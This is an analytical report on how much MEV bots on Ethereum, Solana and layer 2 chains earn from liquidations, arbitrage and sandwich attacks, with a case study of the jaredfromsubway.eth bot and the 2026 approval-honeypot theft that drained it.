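In March 2020 ETH lost more than 40% of its value in a day. MakerDAO, then the leading lending protocol, auctioned its borrowers' collateral. Gas prices soared, and many bots failed to get their bids through or ran out of DAI, the token they had to pay with. A few bidders won more than $8 million worth of ETH for almost nothing. Flash loans couldn't have helped the bots that ran out of DAI, because the loans must be repaid within one transaction and each auction lasted longer than that.

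On October 10, 2025, new US tariffs on Chinese imports set off another crash. Chaos Labs put liquidations on Aave at about $180 million and the bonuses at about $10 million, including the $1 million that went to Aave. Aave later put the day's liquidations at more than $250 million.

Sevim and Torres calculated what the ten most active liquidators on each of three layer 2 chains made that day. All 30 earned more than they spent on transaction fees, though the figures don't deduct flash-loan fees or the cost of selling the collateral. On Arbitrum, the ten made about $2.5 million in total. One of them made $915,453 from 59 liquidations, more than half of it from a single loan. At the low end, a bot on Optimism made $421 from 37 liquidations.

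The crash of early February 2026 was larger. Over seven days, liquidators seized about $467 million of collateral on Aave in 18,860 liquidations, according to Chaos Labs (2026). They received about $22 million in bonuses, or roughly $1,170 per liquidation before costs. *Collateral Liquidation* (2026) reports, from Datum Labs' data for Ethereum, that liquidators seized about $187 million in a week on Aave, Morpho and SparkLend in June, when ETH fell to around $1,500. At February's bonus rate, they would have received about $9 million.

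A few bots take most of this income. *Collateral Liquidation* counts 575 addresses that competed for liquidations on those three protocols between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and five of them took about 87% of the profit. Liquidations are less concentrated by number, evidently because the leaders liquidate the larger loans. In *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026), which covers 2023, 2024 and part of 2026, the top five made 46% of the 18,750 Aave liquidations on Ethereum.

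*Collateral Liquidation* puts the total profit at $207.6 million, which looks too high to be what the bots kept. It is about 10% of the roughly $2 billion of collateral in the same analysis, twice February's bonus rate. The "net profit" on Liquidator Economy's dashboard, which covers the same protocols, can also overstate earnings because, according to the site's *Methodology*, it deducts gas but not flash-loan fees or the cost of selling the collateral.

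### Is capital a barrier?

Flash loans remove the need for trading capital only when the whole trade fits in a single transaction. They can't fund a sandwich attack, an arbitrage between chains or a CEX-DEX arbitrage. Wu and colleagues estimate that 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from CEX-DEX arbitrage on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025, before tips and other costs.

Even a liquidation can require a large balance. During the February 2026 crash, one borrower's collateral was mainly AAVE, Aave's own token, and amounted to about 2% of the token's supply. The pools were too shallow to absorb it, so liquidators mostly took $0.5 million to $1.5 million at a time. Then the trading firm Wintermute repaid $10.14 million in one transaction and received AAVE worth $10.82 million. Chaos Labs concluded from the later transfers that the firm had probably sold the tokens through a private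 trading desk. A bot using a flash loan would have had to sell most of them in the pools immediately, and the resulting drop in price could easily have cost it the entire $684,000 bonus.

A bot with very little money can carry out small liquidations and arbitrages between pools. On Ethereum, it can submit a bundle that executes only if the trade succeeds, and pay the tip out of the proceeds. On a layer 2 chain, an attempt often costs only cents, so a few dollars' worth of ETH is enough to start.

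However, the most active liquidator on Arbitrum during the October 2025 crash had 14,197 transactions fail, which was 99% of those it sent speculatively. It paid $53,693 in fees and still made $313,737 that day, but a bot with $50 would have run out of gas money early on.

Pahari and colleagues measured the effect of such costs between September 2023 and July 2025. When only the fees for successful trades were counted, 82% of the bots on Base and 60% of those on Optimism made a profit. Including the fees for failed attempts lowered those shares to 28% and 24%. On Ethereum, where private bundles keep most failed attempts off the chain, the share fell only from 75% to 72%.

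Among bots that sent speculative attempts on Base, 71% of liquidation bots were profitable after all fees, compared with 23% of arbitrage bots. These figures leave out the cost of servers and data, and the work of writing the software. A liquidation bot may have to track the health factors of tens of thousands of borrowers, and it must keep running through quiet months to be ready for the next crash.

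Easy funding also helps a bot's competitors. *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a market in which the cost of taking part determines how many liquidators compete. When anyone can borrow the $5,000 for the example liquidation for $2.50, having the money gives a bot no advantage. The bot has to be faster than its rivals, find loans they have missed or offer the builder a larger tip.

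## How much do the bots earn in total?

Published estimates of what MEV bots earn range from about $100 million to $3 billion a year. The estimates differ because they cover different strategies and chains, value obscure tokens differently, and often count revenue as profit.

### How researchers make the estimates

Searchers rarely publish financial accounts, so researchers reconstruct their trades from the chain's public record. They look for transactions that match known strategies, convert the tokens gained into dollars and, in some studies, subtract costs.

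Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, wrote rules to detect three strategies on Ethereum. Liquidations are the easiest to find because lending contracts record them. An arbitrage is a single transaction whose swaps form a loop, ending in the token they began with. In a sandwich attack, the bot's purchase, the victim's trade and the bot's sale must occur in that order within one block, and the bot must sell between 90% and 110% of what it bought. In about 80% of the sandwich attacks they found, the bot sold exactly what it bought. In the other 147,098, the amounts differed by up to 10%.

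With these rules, Qin and colleagues counted $540.5 million between December 2018 and August 2021. Arbitrage brought in $277.0 million, sandwich attacks $174.3 million and liquidations $89.2 million. The total leaves out sandwich attacks that span several blocks, and it may include innocent trades that happened to fall in the right order. By comparison, the $6 million in *Flash Boys 2.0* came from a single strategy on a few exchanges.

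Costs can make an even larger difference than coverage. On May 10, 2025, a bot spent 1.587 ETH on a token called RATO just before a victim's purchase, then sold it for 1.642 ETH. EigenPhi, a company that tracks MEV, put the bot's costs at $124.03 and its net profit at $4.32, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025). A study that reported the gain before costs would show about $128, or 30 times as much.

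Estimates can also include the same money more than once. In the earlier backrun example, the searcher took in $72 and tipped the builder $60. If the builder passes $55 of that to the proposer, adding up the revenue of all three gives $187, although the trade brought in only $72.

Other estimates also include MEV that nobody captured. Mancino and Sevim cite research by Gogol and colleagues that found more than 500,000 unexploited arbitrage opportunities on layer 2 chains.

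CEX-DEX arbitrage is easy to miss because its on-chain half looks much like an ordinary swap. According to *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026), researchers long believed that most MEV came from sandwich attacks and arbitrage between pools, partly because these were easier to detect.

### How three small trades became $4.7 million

In spring 2026, EigenPhi's dashboard showed that sandwich bots on Ethereum had made $4.749 million in 30 days and spent $1.404 million on gas and tips. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis posted on the forum of the research group Flashbots on April 7, 2026, called this suspicious because sandwich bots compete fiercely and shouldn't be able to keep most of what they take in. Three attacks made up about 99% of the reported profit and cost the bots a total of $7.05.

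The largest, on March 10, showed a profit of $2.36 million, although its two victims had spent about $725 between them and lost at most $113. The attack left the bot with 0.000473 of a token called COW. EigenPhi valued these leftover tokens at $5 billion per COW because the bot's last swap had exchanged about a ten-billionth of a COW for half a dollar. On Uniswap, the leftover tokens would have sold for less than a cent.

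EigenPhi credited the bot with $1.79 million for the second attack, which involved NSWP, a token that charges a 90% fee on every trade. The bot paid 9.6481 ETH for a nominal 74,009 tokens but received only about 7,400 after the fee. A victim then spent $1.44, and the bot sold its tokens for 9.6487 ETH. EigenPhi treated the other 66,608 tokens as unsold and valued them at the price of that final sale. That price appeared ten times higher than it was because, after the fee, only 740 of the tokens sold reached the pool. The bot actually gained $1.22 and spent $1.22 on gas.

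In the third, the bot spent 270 ETH, about $544,000, on a token that had traded only a few times. It sold nearly all of its tokens after the victim's $4.03 purchase and made 19 cents. EigenPhi missed most of the sale, so it counted the tokens as profit and showed a gain of $545,000.

Correcting the three trades cuts the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1, and the average price impact on a victim's trade from about $98 to $22. The total profit for all sandwich bots on Ethereum that month falls to roughly $50,000. The analysis examined only these three trades, so smaller errors may remain in either direction. It also describes EigenPhi as the best public tool of its kind, which suggests that other dashboards are no more reliable.

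### Arbitrage on five chains

*Crypto arbitrage*, by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found a similar problem on a larger scale. It examined the 12 months to August 29, 2026 on Ethereum and four low-fee chains (Base, Arbitrum, BNB Chain and Polygon). It counted a transaction as arbitrage if the trader ended with more of at least one token and no less of any other. This simple test yielded 160.6 million trades and $762.5 million in profit.

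A test that counted only profitable transactions overstated one month's profit, because it ignored the separate transactions in which the owner of an Ethereum contract returned the ETH it had received. The contract's 29 counted trades made up more than half of that month's measured profit. In each, it appeared to turn about $260 into 435 ETH, or roughly $900,000. Bitquery then checked everything that had entered and left the contract over 30 days and found that it had received 220,644.816 ETH and sent out 220,643.980, which left it with about $1,700.

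Bitquery therefore dropped every trade whose profit exceeded the money put into it. That left 139.1 million trades and $100.5 million in profit, 13% of the original figure. After gas fees, the profit was $95.8 million, or 69 cents per trade.

Even the lower figure is more than the bots kept, because it evidently doesn't deduct most tips. In a 30-day sample on Ethereum, owners kept 41.3% of their bots' arbitrage profit. On BNB Chain, the busiest bots paid one relay about as much as their measured profit, although some of those payments may have been for other trades. Bitquery found no such payments within arbitrage transactions on Base, Arbitrum or Polygon.

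The stricter test can still overstate profit. In November 2023, three trades by one Arbitrum contract passed it with a combined profit of about $4 million, but the contract's balance rose by only about $1 million that month. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out any arbitrage with a step missing from the data, and Bitquery could read only part of the trading on three Ethereum exchanges.

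Bitquery's yearly totals, in millions of dollars before tips, show how much the business has shrunk since 2021.

| Year | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base | Arbitrum | Polygon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 66.7 | 0.3 | – | – | under 0.1 | 67.0 |
| 2021 | 655.0 | 267.8 | – | – | 24.4 | 947.2 |
| 2022 | 234.6 | 79.3 | – | 1.2 | 9.5 | 324.6 |
| 2023 | 86.0 | 20.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 124.7 |
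| 2024 | 85.5 | 59.2 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 180.4 |
| 2025 | 30.5 | 99.8 | 20.7 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 159.2 |
| 2026 (8 months) | 19.6 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 53.0 |

The 2026 total includes $4.0 million from Robinhood Chain, which had been open for only two months. Much of BNB Chain's high figure for 2025 came from a few days in December. On December 19, bots made $7.1 million there, 99.5% of it from 100 of the day's 264,969 trades. Bitquery traced those 100 trades and found they were real. The bots were buying a thinly traded token on one exchange and selling it on another.

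Other researchers get different results for the same years. Mancino and Sevim report that Chi and colleagues estimated about $675 million from arbitrage and sandwich attacks together on Ethereum before September 2022. Bitquery's figure for 2020 and 2021 is higher, at $722 million, even though it covers only arbitrage. For May 2024, Arkham (2024) quotes EigenPhi's figure of $4.4 million in arbitrage profit over 30 days. Bitquery's total for that year averages $7.1 million a month on Ethereum. EigenPhi deducts tips, which may explain most of that gap.

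### Four strategies on Ethereum

The most useful single dataset for Ethereum is libMEV, because it separates tips from what searchers kept. Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, used its records of 2.2 million trades from September 2024 to August 2025. Searchers extracted $168.5 million in total:

- $66.5 million from sandwich attacks
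- $52.6 million from arbitrage that didn't target a particular user's trade
- $28.2 million from backruns
- $21.2 million from liquidations

They paid $101.3 million of this in tips and had $67.2 million left before other costs.

The average trade extracted $76, but the median was $3. The companion paper *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) reports that 1% of the trades accounted for 68% of the value. A few mispriced tokens could therefore distort this total too.

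EigenPhi's data give a similar result for sandwich attacks. According to TodayOnChain's summary of a Cointelegraph study, traders lost about $60 million to these attacks between November 2024 and October 2025. Monthly takings fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million over that period and have probably fallen further since. In Bitquery's most recent 30-day sample, sandwich bots on Ethereum earned about a fifth as much as arbitrage bots. At that ratio, sandwich bots would earn around $500,000 in an average month of 2026.

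### Solana

Helius reports that bots on Solana completed 90.4 million arbitrages in 2024 and made $142.8 million, an average of $1.58 each. The largest made $3.7 million. The count comes from Jito's detection software, which covers all Solana transactions, not only those sent through Jito. Helius describes the $142.8 million as profit but doesn't say whether tips have been deducted.

Tips are a poor measure of what bots earn on Solana. Users and applications paid 3.75 million SOL in tips through Jito in 2024, worth $375 million even at $100 per SOL. Helius says most of this came from people who wanted to be first to buy a token or seize an opportunity. "MEV revenue" in reports often refers to these payments. In spring 2024, for instance, Blockworks' *MEV collected by validators is now higher on Solana than on Ethereum* put the figure at almost $7 million a week, which is what validators received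 rather than what searchers earned.

Tips have since dropped sharply. They totaled $19.85 million in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $79 million a year, which is at most 21% of the 2024 total.

Earnings from sandwich attacks on Solana are harder to estimate. One program, which Jito believed was behind nearly half of the attacks, made $13.43 million in the 30 days to January 5, 2025 and paid $4.63 million in tips. At that rate, all the sandwich bots would have made about $27 million a month. BlockEden.xyz's *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* (2026) claims that sandwich bots took $370 million to $500 million from Solana users over 16 months. To take that much, the bots would have had to keep up roughly the same pace throughout, but Helius describes the month it measured as close to a record for activity on the network.

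### Trades between chains, layer 2 chains and prediction markets

Bots earn a small total from arbitrage between blockchains. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz et al., 2025) found 242,535 such trades on nine blockchains between September 2023 and August 2024. The bots traded $868.64 million and took in $10.05 million. Mancino and Sevim put their profit after costs at $8.65 million, which is about $36 per trade. Activity grew 5.5-fold during the study period, so the current total may be higher.

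Arbitrages across three or more chains add almost nothing to the total. Mancino and colleagues searched more than 2.4 billion transactions on 12 networks and found ten, of which six were profitable.

Sandwich attacks barely exist on layer 2 chains. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for trades that fit the pattern and found that, on every chain in the study, the median match gained about a tenth of a cent before costs and lost money after them. Most were probably not deliberate attacks. Bitquery also found that sandwich bots lost money on Base and BNB Chain.

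Prediction markets offer another kind of arbitrage. On Polymarket, which runs on Polygon, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and others that pay $1 if it doesn't. A bot that buys one of each for less than $1 in total locks in a profit, because one of them must pay out. None of the totals here include Polymarket. Bitquery left it out of its figures, although it accounts for most of the activity on Polygon.

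### Can bots really make $3 billion a year?

BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, also wrote in April 2026, without giving a source, that MEV on Ethereum was on track to exceed $3 billion a year. In the same sentence, it put "extractable value" at $180 million a month, which comes to $2.16 billion a year and may include opportunities that nobody took.

The measurements don't support either number. The $3 billion is nearly 18 times what libMEV recorded for the year to August 2025, and more than three times what arbitrage brought in across all the chains Bitquery covered in 2021, the best year on record. Even with CEX-DEX arbitrage added to the libMEV total, the figure for Ethereum would be only about a tenth of $3 billion.

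Sandwich attacks took about $60 million from Ethereum users in the year to October 2025, according to EigenPhi's data. People often claim the loss is hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Eco, a cryptocurrency company, attributes that higher figure to EigenPhi.

A third figure has a real source but is misleading. Mancino and Sevim cite a study by Bagourd and Francois that found at least $213 million in MEV on Polygon, but *Slow and Steady* (2026) points out that one opportunity made up $165 million of it. The other 7.7 million or so transactions brought in about $48 million. Bagourd and Francois found only $250,000 on Arbitrum and $120,000 on Optimism.

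### What searchers take in and keep

These are the best available estimates. No two of them measure quite the same thing.

| Source | Chain and period | Strategies | Amount | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flash Boys 2.0* | Ethereum, late 2017 to early 2019 | One kind of arbitrage | Over $6 million | Gross |
| Qin and colleagues | Ethereum, Dec 2018–Aug 2021 | Arbitrage, sandwich attacks, liquidations | $540.5 million | Called profit, probably gross |
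| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum, Aug 2023–Mar 2025 | CEX-DEX arbitrage | $233.8 million | Gross |
| *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* | Nine chains, Sept 2023–Aug 2024 | Arbitrage between chains | $10.05 million | Gross; $8.65 million net |
| Helius | Solana, 2024 | Arbitrage | $142.8 million | Called profit, unclear whether after tips |
| Adadurov and colleagues | Ethereum, Sept 2024–Aug 2025 | Arbitrage, backruns, sandwich attacks, liquidations | $168.5 million | Gross; $67.2 million after tips |
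| Bitquery | Five chains, year to Aug 2026 | Arbitrage within one transaction | $100.5 million | Gross; $95.8 million after gas |
| *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* | Ethereum, 30 days in spring 2026 | Sandwich attacks | $4.75 million, or about $50,000 corrected | Net |

An annual total for 2026 has to combine recent figures with older ones. The least certain parts are CEX-DEX arbitrage and Solana. CEX-DEX searchers took in about $150 million a year in the period Wu and colleagues studied. If their takings have since fallen by two thirds, as those from ordinary arbitrage on Ethereum have, they now take in about $50 million a year.

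For Solana, the low figure assumes that arbitrage has fallen as much as tips have. The high figure assumes that arbitrage hasn't fallen and adds about $70 million for sandwich attacks, or 21% of their peak rate.

The estimates of how much searchers keep are even rougher. They assume the same shares as in the studies above: about 13% for sandwich attacks on Ethereum, two thirds for liquidations and for Solana, and 40% for CEX-DEX arbitrage, which is the average across all the libMEV trades. For arbitrage on the five chains, the range depends mostly on how much of their profit the bots on BNB Chain pay out.

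| Millions of dollars a year | Taken in | Kept after gas and tips |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage on Bitquery's five chains | 100 | 25–80 |
| Sandwich attacks on Ethereum | 5–30 | 1–4 |
| Liquidations | 40–60 | 25–40 |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage on Ethereum | 50–150 | 20–60 |
| Arbitrage and sandwich attacks on Solana | 30–210 | 20–140 |
| Arbitrage between chains | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | **235–560** | **100–333** |

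The liquidation figures are based on the three crashes between October 2025 and June 2026, when bonuses totaled about $41 million. The table leaves out prediction markets, just-in-time liquidity and several smaller chains.

Searchers as a group probably take in $235 million to $560 million a year and keep $100 million to $330 million. From that they still have to pay for servers, data, staff and most of their failed attempts.

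## How much did jaredfromsubway.eth, the best-known bot, keep?

In its first ten weeks, the bot jaredfromsubway.eth took in $40.65 million from sandwich attacks on Ethereum and kept about $6.3 million, or 15%. These figures come from EigenPhi's report on the bot, which CoinMarketCap republished as *EigenPhi*. The report covers February 27 to May 8, 2023, the only period with detailed public accounts. Some news outlets mistakenly reported the $34 million the bot spent on gas as its profit.

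The bot ran for three more years, but there is much less data for that period. The available figures include a gas total up to June 2024, estimates of the bot's share of all sandwich attacks, and a theft of about $7.5 million in June 2026.

### The memecoin boom of April 2023

The name jaredfromsubway.eth is a label for the owner's Ethereum address and a joke about sandwich attacks, since Jared Fogle advertised the sandwich chain Subway. The owner is anonymous. In Crypticwoods' 2023 *Interview with jaredfromsubway*, a representative of the bot said only that the team was small, "Anywhere between 1 and 10,000 people". The representative had learned how sandwich attacks work from the interviewer's code.

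By EigenPhi's count, the bot made $460,000 in its first seven weeks. On April 14 a memecoin called PEPE launched, and within days its total supply was worth close to $120 million. Memecoins attract inexperienced buyers who accept a lot of slippage so that their purchases go through quickly. The bot made $2.7 million in the week of April 17, nearly six times its profit up to then. More than 60% of Ethereum's blocks that week contained at least one of its transactions. Unchained reports that it spent 455 ETH (about $950,000) on gas in 24 hours, or 7% of all the gas spent on the network.

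EigenPhi attributes part of this success to the bot's stock of tokens. It had used about 7,082 different tokens in attacks by April 25 and held more than 800 kinds at its peak, far more than the next-largest sandwich bot. A bot that already owns a token can also attack people who are selling it, by selling first and buying back afterwards. The bot also kept some tokens whose prices were rising, including PEPE. The representative said the team chose these with predictive models that used machine learning and measures of online sentiment.

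### Which figure was the profit?

EigenPhi put the bot's revenue at $40.65 million, its gas costs at $34.35 million and its profit at $6.3 million. The Daily Hodl (2023) mistook the gas costs for profit, reporting "a staggering profit of $34.35 million". The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months* (2023) also swapped the two figures, subtracting $6 million in fees from $40 million in revenue to get a profit of $34 million.

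About two hours after publication, The Block changed its headline and added an estimate from Yannick, a pseudonymous searcher who ran similar bots. He put the profit at $3.5 million to $4.5 million and said that EigenPhi usually overestimates revenue. The updated article still swaps the fee and profit figures.

| Millions of dollars | Revenue | Gas | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenPhi | 40.65 | 34.35 | 6.3 |
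| The Daily Hodl | 40.6 | – | 34.35 |
| The Block | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Yannick's profit, with EigenPhi's gas | 37.85–38.85 | 34.35 | 3.5–4.5 |

The subtraction works either way, but the bot's public gas payments rule out one reading. The bot had already spent about $7 million on gas by April 18, so it can't have spent only $6 million by May 8, when EigenPhi's period ended.

Gas is also the most reliable of the three numbers, because every transaction records what its sender paid. Revenue is an estimate, and *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* later found errors in the dashboard, which makes Yannick's criticism credible. If he was right about the profit, the bot kept 9% to 12% of its revenue.

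EigenPhi found no separate tips to builders or validators, so the $34.35 million in gas must include the priority fees the bot paid for its place in each block. The representative likewise said most of what victims lose goes to validators.

Yannick complained that he had been paying out 97% of his takings "for months" when jaredfromsubway.eth, a newcomer, began paying 99.9%. If the bot had paid that share on every trade, it would have kept only about $40,000 of its $40.65 million. It must therefore have paid 99.9% only in some contests, or paid that share of only part of what it earned from them. Yannick noted that it attacked trades in several tokens with a single transaction and added arbitrage at the end, which earned it income a simpler bot would have missed.

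Outsiders can't calculate the owner's actual profit from any of these figures. EigenPhi left out gains and losses on the tokens the bot held, and these could have been larger than its profit from sandwich attacks. The owner may also have traded through other addresses or on a centralized exchange, or had private arrangements with builders. The chain doesn't record the cost of servers and staff. The representative said the team kept most of its profit in ETH and withdrew only enough to live on, but nobody can check this.

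The representative also complained about "ridiculous numbers" for MEV profits, without naming a source, and praised Crypticwoods' own dashboard, libMEV, as accurate. Crypticwoods discloses that it later received a grant from the bot, so the representative's praise isn't independent evidence that libMEV's data is right.

### What is known about later profits?

According to ForkLog's *MEV Bot Emerges as Ethereum's Top Gas Consumer*, the bot had spent 77,115 ETH (worth $176.7 million at the prices of the time) on gas since its launch. ChainCatcher's *Data* gives almost the same total and dates it to June 2024. In one day that month, the bot paid 215 ETH in gas, more than any other address on Ethereum.

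If gas had taken the same share of revenue throughout as it did in early 2023, the bot would have made about $32 million by June 2024. Yannick's lower figures imply $18 million to $23 million. Both estimates assume that a ratio measured over ten weeks, mostly during a memecoin boom, held for 16 months.

ForkLog also repeats a claim from an X account that the bot generated "hundreds of ETH daily". The account probably didn't belong to the owner, because the representative had said that the team had no public social media accounts and that anyone posting as the bot was an impostor.

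In August 2024 the owner deployed a new version of the bot's contract. Okwatch reports in *Infamous ‘jaredfromsubway’ MEV Bot Resurfaces with New Attacks* that it made about 765 ETH, or close to $2 million, from its first 85,000 transactions. It is unclear whether that figure is before or after gas. The bot could trade for months without anyone approving each transaction, but people had to redesign it to improve its tactics.

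The new version soon accounted for most sandwich attacks. *Sandwiched and Silent* found that an address linked to jaredfromsubway.eth carried out 1,901 of the attacks on private trades that the paper counted in late 2024, or 65%. The bot's reported share of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum was about 70% between November 2024 and October 2025.

If the bot's attacks were of average size, its 70% share of traders' $60 million in losses was roughly $42 million. It would have kept about $6 million of that at its 2023 rate of 15%. It may have kept more, because gas on Ethereum had become cheaper. Heimbach and colleagues found that, among bots that attacked private trades, those active in 2024 gave up as much as 86% of their gross profit in fees, while two still active in 2026 gave up 37% and 30%.

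A lifetime figure of 117,000 ETH also circulates. Its origin is unclear, but it is almost certainly revenue rather than profit. The higher estimate of the bot's profit up to June 2024 is about 14,000 ETH. All sandwich bots on Ethereum together took only about 20,000 ETH in the year to October 2025, converted at $3,000 per ETH. Even if this bot had taken that much in each of the two years after June 2024 and paid no costs, its total profit would have been about 54,000 ETH, less than half of 117,000.

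The 117,000 ETH figure is plausible if it means revenue. If the ratio of revenue to gas spending stayed at its 2023 level, the 77,115 ETH spent on gas implies revenue of about 91,000 ETH by June 2024. A 70% share of sandwich attacks would have added about 14,000 ETH in the year to October 2025. The remaining months could account for the other 12,000 ETH.

### How an attacker took $7.5 million

By 2026 the bot sometimes used large sums to attack very small trades. In May it used more than $1.14 million to attack one of Vitalik Buterin's swaps, which was worth a few dollars, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). So the bot's contract held millions of dollars in USDC, USDT (another dollar token) and WETH, a token that anyone can exchange one for one with ETH.

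On June 20, 2026, an attacker emptied the bot by exploiting token approvals. An approval, which many ordinary trades need, lets another contract collect up to a set amount of a token from an account. Each collection reduces the approval by the amount taken, and the rest stays valid until the account's owner cancels it.

The attacker built a fake market. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* counts 131 fake tokens, which posed as wrapped versions of real ones. One of them, fWETH, appeared to be worth exactly one WETH because its contract issued one for each WETH paid in. The attacker also set up about 44 pools in which these tokens traded at inconsistent prices, so that the bot's software would find what looked like arbitrage. The trades initially worked like this:

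1. The bot approved the fWETH contract to collect a small amount of WETH.
2. The contract collected the WETH and issued the same amount of fWETH.
3. The bot swapped the fWETH for another fake token in one pool, then swapped that token for WETH in a second pool, where the attacker had left some real WETH as bait.

In its first such trade, the bot paid in 0.00739 WETH and got back 0.00857, a gain of about $2. It made the same gain again in the same transaction. The attacker funded both gains.

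The attacker then changed step 2 so that the fake contracts still issued their tokens but no longer collected the bot's WETH, which left the approval unused. The bot still finished each trade with slightly more money than it started with, so a program that checked only the final balance would not have detected a problem.

According to BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), the contracts skipped the collection only in blocks where the attacker had already sent them an activation signal, and otherwise behaved normally. The attacker probably paid builders to put the signal in the same block as the bot's trade.

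*The Predator Becomes the Prey*, by Blockaid, a company that sells protection against such attacks, traces how the approvals grew from about 0.007 WETH to 92.16 WETH, or roughly $160,000, per contract. The bot granted 423 approvals in 42 transactions, the last of them about six blocks before the theft. At 18:49 UTC, one transaction called 66 of the fake contracts, which used the open approvals to collect 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT. The attacker didn't need the owner's private key or a flaw in any exchange.

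The first bait trade came about 21 hours before the theft, according to block numbers from CertiK and BlockSec. The unused approvals began less than an hour before the theft, according to CertiK's block numbers. Press reports instead described a campaign of several weeks.

### Was the loss $7.5 million or $15 million?

The stolen tokens were worth about $7.5 million. The attacker exchanged them for roughly 4,427 ETH, which The Block valued at $7.7 million, so the difference comes from the price of ETH.

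The $15 million figure came from an X account that used the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward. The account had changed its username eight times and previously promoted a token and a giveaway. BlockSec put $15 million in its headline table and attributed the figure to the bot's owner, but when it traced the theft itself, it found about $7.5 million.

The owner's real response supports the lower figure. According to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*, the owner sent a message from the bot's own address that began "Well played" and asked the attacker to return 2,150 ETH, about half of what the attacker had received, within 48 hours or face legal action. Blockaid reports that nobody recovered any of the money, and CertiK found that the attacker put 3,000 ETH into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from.

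The theft cost the owner more than the $6.3 million the bot had made in its first ten weeks, and perhaps more than it made in the year to October 2025. A fairly simple software change would have prevented it. After each trade, the bot could have canceled any part of its approval that the other contract hadn't used, for some extra gas. Blockaid suggested blocking approvals to any contract not on a trusted list. That would have been safer but more expensive for this bot, which made its money by trading thousands of obscure tokens as soon as they became profitable.

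The team had known about this kind of danger since at least 2023. In the interview, the representative said that anyone running such a bot had to accept that its contract "could be drained at any moment". An earlier attack had taken eight-figure sums from competitors but nothing from jaredfromsubway.eth, possibly because the team had added safety checks a few days before. On another occasion, the representative saw the bot's balance jump by well over $1 million. A competitor had sent the money by mistake, and the team took hours to work out what had happened and decide to return it.

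## Why does competition between bots erode their profits?

Several bots usually find the same MEV opportunity, and only one can take it. They bid for priority, so the winner has to pay nearly as much as the runner-up could have earned. On Ethereum, most of this money goes to builders and validators as tips. On layer 2 chains such as Base and Optimism, bots instead lose much of their income to fees for failed attempts.

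### The race as an auction

The arbitrage between two pools described earlier yields $470. Suppose two bots find it, but the second bot's contract needs more gas, so it could earn only $460. If they bid openly, the second bot drops out at $460. The first wins by bidding slightly more and keeps about $10. If the second bot were just as efficient, the winner would keep almost nothing.

Bundle auctions on Ethereum use sealed bids, so neither bot knows where the other would stop. A bot that bids the full $470 can't make a profit, so it bids less and accepts some risk of losing. In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov and colleagues give the standard formula for the best bid. If n bots draw their values independently from the same distribution, and F(y) is the probability that a given rival's value is below y, a bot with value v should bid

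b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ dy / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second term is the profit the bot keeps if it wins, and it shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $500 and n bots are bidding, the best bid is (n − 1)/n of the bot's own value. A bot with a $470 opportunity bids $235 against one rival, $423 against nine and $446.50 against 19. On average, the builder receives the same amount as in an open auction.

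Real bots' values are correlated because they all read the same pools and calculate similar profits. This brings the second-highest value closer to the highest and leaves less for the winner. The correlation also makes the type of auction matter. In simulations with five bidders and moderately correlated values, an open auction brought the builder 17% more than a sealed one.

Searchers also risk being copied by the builder, who sees every bundle and could replace the winning trade with its own copy. In *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, Adadurov and colleagues estimate that a builder could capture about 74% of an arbitrage's value by doing this. A searcher with a $470 arbitrage would need to tip at least $348 to leave the builder no gain from copying it, even if no rival searcher had found the trade. The 74% estimate comes from fitting a model to the tips on large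 trades and isn't evidence that builders actually copy them.

Builders face the same pressure when they bid for the block, as *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) explains. The three largest builders' profit margins in the study ranged from slightly below zero to just over 5% of the block's value. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) simulated 1,000 of these auctions. The winning bid averaged almost exactly the second-highest builder's valuation, and proposers received nearly 95% of the block's value.

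### When does the winner keep more?

The winner's profit depends on how much more it can earn from a trade than its best rival could. If the best rival could earn only $300 from the $470 trade, the winner needs to tip only a little over $300 and keeps almost $170. A bot can gain this advantage by finding trades that others miss, having access that others lack, or executing the same trade at a lower cost.

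Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, analyzed the 2023 activity of 855 arbitrage contracts on Ethereum. The contracts took in $37.79 million and kept $8.88 million after fees and tips. They separated out the contracts with the highest average profit per trade and those with the most trades.

| Contracts | Number | Trades | Average profit per trade | Share of revenue kept | Share of all profit |
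|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High profit per trade | 74 | 3,323 | $375 | 76% | 14% |
| High volume | 88 | 510,620 | $13 | 23% | 74% |
| All others | 693 | 63,321 | $17 | 15% | 12% |
| **Total** | **855** | **577,264** | **$15** | **23%** | **100%** |

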